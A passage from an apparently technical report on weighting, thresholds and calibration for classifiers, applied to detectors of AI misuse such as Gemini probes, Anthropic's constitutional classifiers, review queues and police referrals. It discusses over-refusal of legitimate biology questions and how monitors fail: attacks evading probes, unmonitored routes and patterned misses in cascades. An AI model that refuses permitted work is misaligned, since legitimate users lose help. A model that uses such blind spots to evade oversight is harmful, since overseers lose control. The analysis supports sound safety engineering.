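Elkan proved the rule but advised against relying on it, because changing the balance of cases hardly changed what the standard methods of the time learned. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so a new balance alters only its estimate of the base rate. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of tests, ends up with much the same tests either way. When dangerous cases are rare, however, pruning the tree afterwards can remove too much, and a popular program called C4.5 often cut it down to a single node that labelled everything harmless. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are, leaving the tree unpruned, smoothing its probabilities and then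 applying the cost-based threshold. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found that resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the costs all produced classifiers on the same curve of sensitivity against false alarms.

The proof assumes that the model learns the true probabilities whichever loss it minimises. That is reasonable with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit those probabilities. In practice, data and flexibility are limited, and the loss affects which patterns the model learns before training stops.

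### A direct test on X-rays and photographs

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether class weighting gives better results when errors are scored with the same weights. They trained deep neural networks to diagnose diseases from 91,324 chest X-rays. They also fine-tuned transformers, the type of network behind language models, to recognise objects in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. In most of the tests, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. If the only classes were danger and no danger, that weight on danger would mean raising the alarm once its probability reached 1%.

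The team trained half the models on the weighted loss and half on ordinary log loss, then converted the second group's probabilities with the many-class version of the odds formula. They ran each condition five times and compared the two procedures on the weighted loss, which only the first group had been trained to minimise, and on classification utility, a weighted measure of correct answers.

| Class given extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Fall in loss | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
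|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
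| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every row. In every row except infiltration, its worst run also beat the best run of weighted training. The gains in utility were much smaller, since a better probability often leads to the same decision. The 27% gain on cats barely changed utility because the transformer already classified nearly every image correctly.

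Detecting pneumonia is the closest of these tasks to detecting misuse, because pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of the training images, or about 200. The test set probably had fewer than a hundred pneumonia images, so a few could shift the utility figures. The team also took each run's best test result during training, which makes both procedures look better than they are. Still, adjusting afterwards had the lower loss for pneumonia at every stage of training.

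Without the conversion, the ordinary models had a higher weighted loss than the models trained with weights. A developer who drops the weights and leaves the threshold at 50% therefore increases the weighted loss.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two roles of a loss function. The first, which they call choosing, is to determine which output is best given what the model has learned. The second, which they call learning, is to determine how much the loss falls when the model gets better at telling cases apart, which affects training through the gradients that adjust the network. Weighting the errors leads to the right choice of output given what the model has learned, but it can weaken the training signal for learning more.

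With a weight of 99, a model that estimates a patient's chance of pneumonia at 30% minimizes its expected loss by reporting 97.7%. If the estimate is 70%, the best report is 99.6%. These reports are nearly the same, so learning to tell the two kinds of patient apart barely lowers the loss.

For two classes, the size of the effect follows from the lowest expected loss at each probability *q*, the function called *h* in the discussion of the value of information. The more sharply *h* curves at *q*, the more the loss falls when the model splits a group of cases at *q* into some with higher risk and some with lower. The curvature is 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) for log loss. With a weight of *w* on dangerous cases, it is

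*w* / [*q*(1 − *q*)(1 + (*w* − 1)*q*)]

The extra term in the denominator grows with *q*, so weighting reduces the reward for learning by more at higher probabilities. The table shows this reward relative to its value under ordinary log loss, with both pairs of weights scaled to the same total.

| Probability of danger | Relative reward, *w* = 99 | Relative reward, *w* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.96 | 1.82 |
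| 0.1% | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Weighting at most doubles the reward below the alarm threshold and weakens it everywhere above the threshold. Autor and colleagues concede that incentives are stronger at extreme probabilities, and that weighting might therefore work best where early learning is very easy.

It isn't obvious that the lost reward should matter, since someone with R at 99 would raise the alarm at both 30% and 70% and doesn't need a model that can tell them apart. Perhaps it matters because features that a network learns from the clearer cases also help with the borderline ones. The theory shows only that the incentive shrinks, and the evidence that the networks did worse comes from the experiments.

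A more ordinary explanation is that weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few examples, such as those 200 pneumonia images. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) cites an older result that unweighted maximum likelihood is the best estimator, given enough data, when the model can represent the truth. Autor and colleagues reject a similar explanation because, if it were true, unweighted training would do better even without the conversion. That reply seems weak, because the weighted loss penalises unconverted probabilities however accurate they are, so a model without the conversion could have the better estimates and still score worse.

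The effect may also be small for detectors that only separate danger from no danger. Autor and colleagues describe the differences in a two-class version of the pneumonia task as statistically significant but economically small. That version comes from *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022), which gave pneumonia 70%, 90% or 99% of the total weight. The model's predictions became less informative when the weight was too high, and weights closer to equal were better for almost any reasonable objective.

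### When weights help

The case for weighting errors during training is strongest when the model can't fit the whole range of probabilities. Suppose risk rises steeply with some feature and then levels off. A linear model can fit the steep part or the flat part, but not both, and a developer who acts when risk reaches 0.1% needs it to fit the low end. Buja and colleagues recommend tailoring the loss to the threshold in such cases, and expect much less benefit for flexible models. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves a similar result for a broad class of decision problems. Estimating first and optimising later works better when the model can represent the truth and data are plentiful, but if the model is wrong, it is better to build the objective into the fitting.

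This fits the X-ray results. Training with weighted log loss and then converting the outputs back is a form of tailoring, because it amounts to training with a proper score that puts more of its weight on low thresholds. Tailoring did not help the deep networks, which are flexible.

*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) compared the options on nine datasets about fraud, marketing, lost customers and credit. Costs differed from case to case, so each case had its own threshold. The table gives average savings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the cheaper of always acting and never acting.

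| Model | No weights, act at 50% | Weights, act at 50% | No weights, act at the cost-based threshold | Weights, act at the cost-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The first column shows results when costs are ignored, and the last shows results when they are counted twice. For logistic regression and the neural network, either mistake is far worse than choosing the less suitable of the two correct procedures. For gradient boosting, ignoring costs is still by far the worst option, but counting them twice saves almost as much as using weights and acting at 50%. With a suitable threshold, only logistic regression, the one linear model, benefited from including costs in training. Its best result, 0.38, came from using the expected cost as the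 training loss.

Another problem with weights is that their influence can fade as a large neural network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this happens if the network can separate the training cases perfectly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that weights can still help early in training. They trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples of each common digit and ten of each rare one. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with or without weights eventually leads to the same solution.

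If a developer sets a weight of 1,000, trains until the network fits every example and then uses a 50% threshold, the detector may therefore behave as if R were 1. Stopping early preserves some of the weighting, but the developer can't directly tell how much.

The effect of weights lasts longer when a developer retrains only the final layer of a large network. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) calculated the weight that minimises the higher of the two classes' error rates. If a fifth of the examples are in the rare class and there is one feature for every five examples, that weight is 7, whereas the usual choice, the ratio of class sizes, is 4. In their model, weights can equalise the two error rates only if the number of rare examples is more than half the number of features, so a final layer with 4,000 features would need over 2,000 dangerous examples.

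Some recent experiments favour weighting:

- *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses for classifying rare kinds of cell. A class-balanced loss raised sensitivity to the rare types by 0.054 and the share of correct identifications among those the model made by 0.031. Moving a threshold usually improves one of these at the expense of the other, so the weighted models had probably learned something extra.
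- *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) fine-tuned language models to detect polarising text. Without class weights, the average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, fell from 0.803 to 0.721 as the models drifted towards always predicting the common class. But a model can do that at a 50% threshold and still rank cases well, so this doesn't show that weighting beats a moved threshold. On another task in the same paper, tuning the thresholds raised the score from 0.14 to 0.556, although the paper states a smaller gain than those figures imply.

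*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that flags self-harm, hate, crime, vulgarity and sexual content. Giving more weight to the rarer categories improved results on text like the training data but made the classifier less robust on text from elsewhere. The exception was a cyberbullying test, where the F1 score for hate rose from 0.671 to 0.687 and false alarms fell. People seeking harmful help will phrase requests in ways that don't appear in the training data, so a developer should weigh the loss of robustness heavily.

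Moving the threshold is the better default for a flexible model. It also lets the developer change R, or set a different threshold for each response, without retraining. If weighting the errors improves the ranking of new cases, the developer can keep the weights, recalibrate the outputs and then apply the threshold *t*.

### Calibration near the threshold

Threshold adjustment depends on accurate probabilities near *t*, and checking them takes a lot of data when *t* is 0.1%. Among 10,000 held-out cases with reported probabilities close to 0.1%, about ten would be dangerous if the model were calibrated. But finding exactly ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the developer would need around 100 dangerous cases, and so around 100,000 labelled cases near the threshold. Obvious attacks and obviously innocent conversations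 don't help with this estimate.

Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of calibration, can look excellent even when forecasts fall on the wrong side of the alarm threshold. It sorts forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed rate in each. With ten bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 10%, so it mixes forecasts from both sides of a 0.1% threshold. A model that reports 0.05% for every case when the true rate is 0.5% has an ECE of only 0.0045, yet at R = 1,000 it misses every alarm it should raise. The developer should use narrow bins around *t*, spaced by log odds, and show the number of real dangers in each.

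Recalibration fits a correction to the model's scores, using cases held out from both training and testing. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases, so it is more flexible but needs more data. Both methods keep the cases in the same order, though some cases may become tied. In the comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, isotonic regression cut the weighted neural network's average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.07, the same as the unweighted network's, and raised its savings at the cost-based threshold from 0.13 to 0.36.

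### Undoing a change in the balance of cases

Developers often balance a dataset by discarding harmless cases or copying dangerous ones. If they keep every dangerous case and a random tenth of the harmless ones, the model overstates the odds of danger tenfold, and dividing its predicted odds by ten corrects this.

The same reasoning gives the correct weight when the training data and real use have different base rates:

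weight on dangerous cases = R × (odds of danger in use) / (odds of danger in the training data)

Suppose half the training conversations are dangerous, one in 1,000 conversations is dangerous in use, and R is 1,000. The weight is 1,000 × (1/999) / 1, or about 1, so the detector already acts at the right point if it is trained without weights and acts when its output passes 50%. Adding a weight of 1,000 would make it act on conversations with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

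Many software packages offer a "balanced" setting, which weights each class by the inverse of its frequency. If the developer then acts when the predicted risk reaches 50%, the base rate determines R. The setting implies an R of 99 when one case in 100 is dangerous and 99,999 when one in 100,000 is, regardless of how much worse a false reassurance actually is than a false alarm.

These formulas assume that training and use differ only in the proportion of cases in each class. Elkan's exact condition is that, within each class, every kind of case must be as common in training as in use. Dangerous conversations written by a developer's own testers are unlikely to meet this condition, and when they don't, only real cases can correct the probabilities.

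Synthetic examples break the condition too. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested several ways of balancing data on five datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting. One of them, SMOTE, invents new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. This changes what the rare class looks like, so the formula for changed proportions failed to correct the model's probabilities. Recalibrating on real data with Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021. Discarding common cases was far more harmful, raising ECE from 0.052 without resampling to 0.186. The F1 score rose under every resampling method, so a developer who checked only F1 would have seen an improvement.

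### With very few dangerous cases

In Liu's most imbalanced dataset, 34 of 2,417 cases were positive. Balancing it by discarding negative cases left about 50 training examples, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.008 to 0.395. A control model trained on an equally small balanced sample did just as badly, so most of the increase came from the lack of data. A developer with few dangerous cases should therefore keep all the harmless ones.

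Isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE on that dataset, 0.006, but this is poor evidence that it works with 34 positives, because always forecasting the base rate would also give an ECE close to zero. Isotonic regression also assigns a probability of exactly zero to every case that scores below the lowest-scoring danger in the calibration data, so that one example sets the score below which there is no alarm. If new dangers resemble the old ones, the chance that the next one scores below all *k* known dangers is 1/(*k* + 1), or about 3% when *k* is 34. At R = 1,000, missing 3% of dangers is as bad as raising 29 false alarms for each danger that arises.

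When a model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan suggests choosing the threshold that had the lowest total loss on past cases. This method has the same problem. When a miss counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, that threshold will usually sit just below the score of the lowest-scoring known danger.

Platt scaling is safer because it uses all the cases to fit its two parameters, though it relies on the curve having the right shape far from most of the dangerous examples. Smoothing avoids zeros, but the standard Laplace method adds one imaginary dangerous case and one imaginary harmless case to each group. A group with no dangerous cases among 500 then gets a probability of 1/502, or 0.2%, which is above the threshold at R = 1,000. Every group of fewer than 999 cases would trigger an alarm, even if it contained no real dangers. Adding imaginary cases in proportion to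 the base rate is more sensible.

If the probabilities near *t* are still guesswork, the developer can send reviewers as many of the highest-ranked cases as they can handle, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample will slowly supply the labelled cases needed for calibration. Until there are enough of them, the developer shouldn't present the cut-off set by reviewer capacity as the threshold derived from the error costs.

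### Signs that something has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The detector flags almost everything | The developer used weights or balanced data and also lowered the threshold |
| Accuracy is very high and the detector flags almost nothing | The developer trained without weights and left the threshold at 50% |
| The average probability on live traffic is far above any plausible base rate | Nobody corrected for weights or resampling |
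| Changing the weight from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes the results on new cases | The network fits its training data perfectly, so the weights have faded |
| F1 or AUC improves while log loss on held-out data gets worse | Training improved the ranking or the labels but damaged the probabilities |
| The calibration report has one bin from 0 to 10%, or no count of real dangers near *t* | Nobody has checked calibration where the alarm depends on it |
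| Many recalibrated probabilities are exactly zero | Isotonic regression had too few dangerous cases |
| Removing one dangerous case, or retraining with a new random seed, moves many cases across *t* | There is too little data to support the threshold |
| Results are good on held-out data and poor on conversations from another source | The dangerous cases in training don't resemble those in use |

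## Scoring detectors of misuse

Suppose a misuse detector screens 100 million exchanges with a language model, 100 of which are real attempts to get harmful help. If the detector wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, it raises about 50,000 false alarms. At 90% sensitivity, it also catches 90 of the real attempts, so fewer than 0.2% of its flags are correct.

That may still be a good detector. A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 1,800, from one in a million to about one in 556, so acting on every flag is better than ignoring them all whenever R is above about 556. R is surely far higher than that if acting means refusing one answer that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it may not be if acting means sending police to somebody's home.

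R also determines which improvement is worth more. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove 25,000 false alarms, while perfect sensitivity would remove ten misses, so perfect sensitivity is worth more only when R is above 2,500.

### Weights on error rates are not costs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes those activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation.

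A probe produces a score, and the team had to choose the score above which it counts as a flag. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with these weights:

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
- 5 for misses
- 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks

The weights apply to rates, and the two rates have different denominators. One percentage point of the false-alarm rate is a hundredth of all harmless requests, while one percentage point of the miss rate is a hundredth of the malicious requests, which are far fewer. Weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily therefore doesn't mean that the team considers one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss, which would make R equal to 0.1.

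To find the R that the weights imply, leave out the hard negatives and write π for the base rate, F for the false-alarm rate and M for the miss rate. The average cost per request, in units of one false alarm, is

(1 − π)F + πRM

The team minimised 50F + 5M. Both formulas lead to the same threshold if they weight M relative to F in the same proportion, so πR/(1 − π) = 5/50, and

R = 0.1(1 − π)/π

The last column below shows the result for an earlier version of the paper's weights, in which misses counted 1 instead of 5.

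| Base rate | Implied R, misses weighted 5 | Implied R, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

If one request in 100,000 is malicious, weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate implies that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer with the same base rate and an R of 1,000 should weight the false-alarm rate 100 times as heavily as the miss rate.

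The team set thresholds on validation data that contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so leaving out the hard negatives makes no difference to the threshold, and their weight of 2 affected only the later comparison of finished detectors. A weight of 2 for hard security questions and 50 for ordinary requests would treat all false alarms as equally bad if the hard questions were one twenty-fifth as common as ordinary requests. If they are more common than that, the weights undervalue the time of the security professionals who ask them.

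Kramár and colleagues give three reasons for their weights: malicious requests are very rare (they write "true negatives", presumably by mistake), a detector should almost never flag ordinary requests, and occasional false alarms on hard negatives are acceptable. The first reason concerns the base rate and the others concern costs, but the weights combine them in one number. Stating π and R separately would be clearer. If attacks became ten times as common and the costs stayed the same, the weight on misses should rise tenfold.

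The team dropped the earlier weights because they led to too many misses. With those weights, the probe the team studied most closely wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary requests and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With the final weights, it wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, the final weights are better when R, the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm, is above about 6,000. If one in 10,000 is malicious, they are better when R is above about 600.

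The weights also affect which detector looks best. With misses weighted 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team had simply prompted to classify requests, had the lowest overall error. With misses weighted 1, it fell to eighth place, behind six probes and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its error rates were the same. The team also tried fixed limits on the false-alarm rate, but found the resulting jumps in the score confusing.

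### What a false-alarm rate of 0.05% means

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, for which the team set limits on false alarms and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks. The limits were an increase of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations, a rate of 5% on single questions, and an increase of 5 percentage points on a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach in its usual direction, and it leaves R unstated.

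A prototype classifier built mainly for robustness refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers to guard against chemical weapons misuse. These blocked 95% of a held-out set of test attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

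*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system flagged 0.05% of all queries in a month-long shadow deployment, a trial on real Claude traffic alongside the live service. That figure includes any real attempts at misuse, but if those are as rare as one in a million queries, they hardly affect it.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. That compares different systems on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also give a figure for their own implementation of the older design, and it is much lower than 0.38%:

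| System | Share of live traffic refused | Serious failures found per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version of the same idea | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Refusals fell by about a third compared with the first row. The final system refuses more than the two intermediate ones, which is reasonable if it is harder to defeat. But its failure rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. If the older design's failure rate still applied, testers would find one failure or none about 12% of the time. The failure rate also isn't a miss rate and can't go into a formula for decision loss, because it counts only the most serious successful attempts by people paid to search for them.

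### When the false alarms fall on scientists

The false-alarm rate over all traffic can be much lower than the rate for the people most likely to receive false alarms. Suppose questions from working chemists make up 1% of traffic and receive all the false refusals. An overall rate of 0.38% then means that 38% of the chemists' questions are wrongly refused, and a rate of 0.05% means that 5% are. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false alarms on chemistry questions than on traffic in general.

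The harm from a false alarm also varies between users. Someone asking out of curiosity loses little from a refusal, but a virologist may be refused at every step of a project, and patients may wait longer for its results. A score that adds 1 for every false alarm treats these cases as equal. A better score would report the false alarm rate for each group of legitimate users and weight it by how much a refusal harms that group.

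Anthropic made this trade-off openly with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions at release because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" and waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. When the classifier flags a question, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. A false alarm therefore does less harm than an outright refusal would, which justifies a lower threshold.

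In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on rules that describe harmless uses in more detail, and these fallbacks became about 85% rarer in its tests. Health and teaching questions benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content but gave no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from better discrimination rather than a higher threshold.

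Some cases are hard to label even after the fact. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic listed the case under misuse, but legitimate scientists also apply for funding. If reviewers disagree about a case like this, a developer could score it both ways and report how much the results change.

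Verifying who is asking can reduce the conflict between safety and access. If misuse is a hundred times rarer among verified researchers than among users in general, the odds that a suspicious question from one of them is malicious are about a hundred times lower. The same alarm threshold therefore lets many more of their questions through. But R may be higher for them, because a trained biologist who intended harm could do more with the answer.

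### A cheap screen and an expensive check

Running a large model over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so both companies use a cascade. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange, and a classifier that needs more examines only some of them. This applies the rule that information is worth gathering only where it could change the decision.

In the earlier example of 100 million exchanges with 100 real attempts, suppose that R is 10,000 and each expensive check costs a hundredth of a false alarm. Checking every exchange would cost as much as a million false alarms, which equals the harm from missing all 100 attempts. Suppose we also have a probe that flags 5.5% of the exchanges, including 95 of the attempts. The expensive check has a sensitivity of 95% on the exchanges it is given.

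| Group | Exchanges | Real attempts | Cost of checking | Harm the check would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probe | 5.5 million | 95 | 55,000 | 902,500 |
| Not flagged | 94.5 million | 5 | 945,000 | 47,500 |

Clearly, the first group is worth checking and the second is not. If the check wrongly flags 0.9% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, the cascade raises about 49,500 false alarms and catches about 90 attempts, almost exactly matching the detector described at the start. The 5.5% is realistic because the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' final system sent that share of traffic on for checking. The whole system added about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

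The probe can tolerate many false alarms because its flags lead to a check instead of a refusal. Its score should therefore reflect how many real attempts it misses, since those never reach the second stage, and how much checking it causes, rather than its false-alarm rate alone.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe passes requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. Doctors use thresholds in the same way when they test only patients whose probability of disease is in the middle range. The cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either detector alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, though the error bars were wide.

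Past a certain point, sending more requests to the language model made the results worse. This is because the language model's verdict replaces the probe's score in this design, and the probe was more accurate on clear cases. Cunningham and colleagues' final system instead averages the two scores with nearly equal weights.

A second stage can also discard true positives. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses monitoring of Claude models inside Anthropic, where a second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold but, in two cases, also lost most of the true positives. He thinks this is probably tolerable if the losses are random, because repeated bad behaviour would still be caught. If the losses follow a pattern, the same behaviour could escape detection every time. A developer should therefore report the sensitivity of the whole cascade for each kind of misuse, as well as the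 sensitivity of each stage.

### When reviewers can read only some of the flags

If a detector flags 50,000 conversations a month and reviewers have time for only K = 2,000, they read the K with the highest scores. The effective threshold is the score of the last conversation they read, so it depends on the length of the queue as well as on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If traffic doubles and K stays the same, the threshold rises, and reviewers no longer reach some conversations they would have read before.

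News events can do the same within days. OpenAI notes that people talk to ChatGPT about mass shootings and other attacks to ask about the news, make sense of what happened or express fear. A detector will give many of these conversations high scores, and each one that enters the top K pushes another case out.

The natural measure for a queue of this kind is the share of all real attempts that appear in the top K. If 60 of the 100 attempts are among the 2,000 cases that reviewers read, the system's sensitivity is at most 60%, even though the detector's own sensitivity is 90%. AUC is a poor substitute because it also depends on how well the detector orders the millions of exchanges that nobody will read.

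Ranking is enough to decide what to read first, but deciding how many reviewers to employ also requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a review costs $5 and finding a real attempt is worth $50,000. A case is worth reading if the probability that it is a real attempt is above 0.01%. If the 2,000th case has a probability of 0.1%, the next one is worth nearly $50 to read, and the developer needs more reviewers. If the probability is 0.001%, reviewers should have stopped earlier. The developer can monitor staffing needs by recording the probability of the last case read each week.

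When cases differ in potential harm, reviewers should rank them by probability multiplied by the harm that a review could prevent. A 0.1% chance of a plot to kill hundreds of people should come before a 20% chance of a small fraud. Reviewers should also consider urgency, since a review next week can do little about violence threatened for tonight.

### Blocking, banning and calling the police

Each response to a flag needs its own threshold. The table uses the earlier rule that a stronger response is worthwhile when *p* exceeds the extra loss it causes divided by the extra harm it prevents. The figures are invented. One unit is the loss from wrongly refusing an answer, and the potential harm is a million units.

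| Response | Extra cost | Extra share of harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the answer | 1 | 10% | 0.001% |
| Also ban the account | 100 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Also refer the user to police | 5,000 | 25% | 2% |

How much harm each response prevents depends on the kind of danger. Refusing may stop someone who needs technical help with a weapon, but it does little about someone who already has a gun and is only talking about using it. Banning that person may only stop the company from seeing what they say next. A referral may then be the only response that prevents much harm, so the threshold for a referral should not simply be a stricter version of the threshold for a ban.

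Developers publish little that would let outsiders check these thresholds. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, receiving 398,000 appeals and overturning 42,000 bans. The overturned bans amount to about 11% of appeals and under 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong, because many people with a good case never appeal. The total also includes bans unrelated to dangerous requests, such as those for using Claude from an unsupported region.

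The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account met OpenAI's threshold for a ban but not for a referral to the police. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some employees wanted the company's leaders to notify the police. In a February 2026 letter, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had improved its referral criteria "several months ago", according to Global News. The change therefore came before the shooting, yet the police learned of the account only afterwards. Lowering a threshold does not affect cases that reviewers have already closed, so a developer that lowers its referral threshold should also apply the new one to old cases, starting with those that came closest to the old one.

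The new criteria allow for users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if their conversations don't spell out a plan. In the letter, O'Leary also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports an allegation that the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised. No court has ruled on these claims.

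OpenAI has also added milder responses that require less evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company said in a post on October 30, 2026 that ChatGPT would become more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI was working on applying the same limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. A slightly less detailed answer does little harm to a teenager who poses no threat, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. To judge the threshold for police referrals, outsiders would need to know how many referrals led police to a real threat and how many cases reviewers considered but did not refer.

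### Misuse that the scores leave out

A detector's measured sensitivity applies only to traffic on which the detector was running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges, so there were no records from which anyone could have noticed the gap.

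Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had written on those platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, which left 62 others. This is reassuring about those exchanges, but the review was itself a detector with an unknown miss rate. It also provides no evidence about other gaps of the same kind, which thezvi considers the main worry.

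A detector's score should account for coverage, the share of misuse attempts that happen where the detector runs. If a detector catches 90% of attempts where it runs, and 10% of all attempts happen where it doesn't, the developer's overall sensitivity is 81%. That figure is too optimistic if the 10% was estimated from traffic and people who intend harm look for unprotected routes, because those routes will then have a larger share of attempts than of traffic. As a simple precaution, the developer can regularly send harmless test messages through every route and confirm that the detector flags them.

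Misuse that nobody discovers inflates measured sensitivity too. Suppose a detector caught 90 attempts and the developer later learned of ten others. Measured sensitivity is 90%, but if another 100 attempts never came to light, the true figure is 45%. Reports of disrupted misuse don't show how many attempts went undiscovered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company found and stopped, so sensitivity calculated from those cases alone would be 100%.

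Tests with known attacks avoid this problem, but the result depends on which attacks the developer includes. The main probe in Kramár and colleagues' paper missed 2.4% of the attacks in one test set and 42% in another. An average of the two rates would not describe either set, and people who intend harm will tend to use the attacks that evade detection.

When misuse is this rare, a random sample of unflagged exchanges must be very large to include any attempts the detector missed. In the opening example, there are ten missed attempts among nearly 100 million unflagged exchanges. A random sample of 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 26 million. Sampling more heavily from exchanges with higher detector scores, and correcting for this in the estimate, is much more efficient, but it mainly finds attempts that scored just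 below the threshold for flagging.

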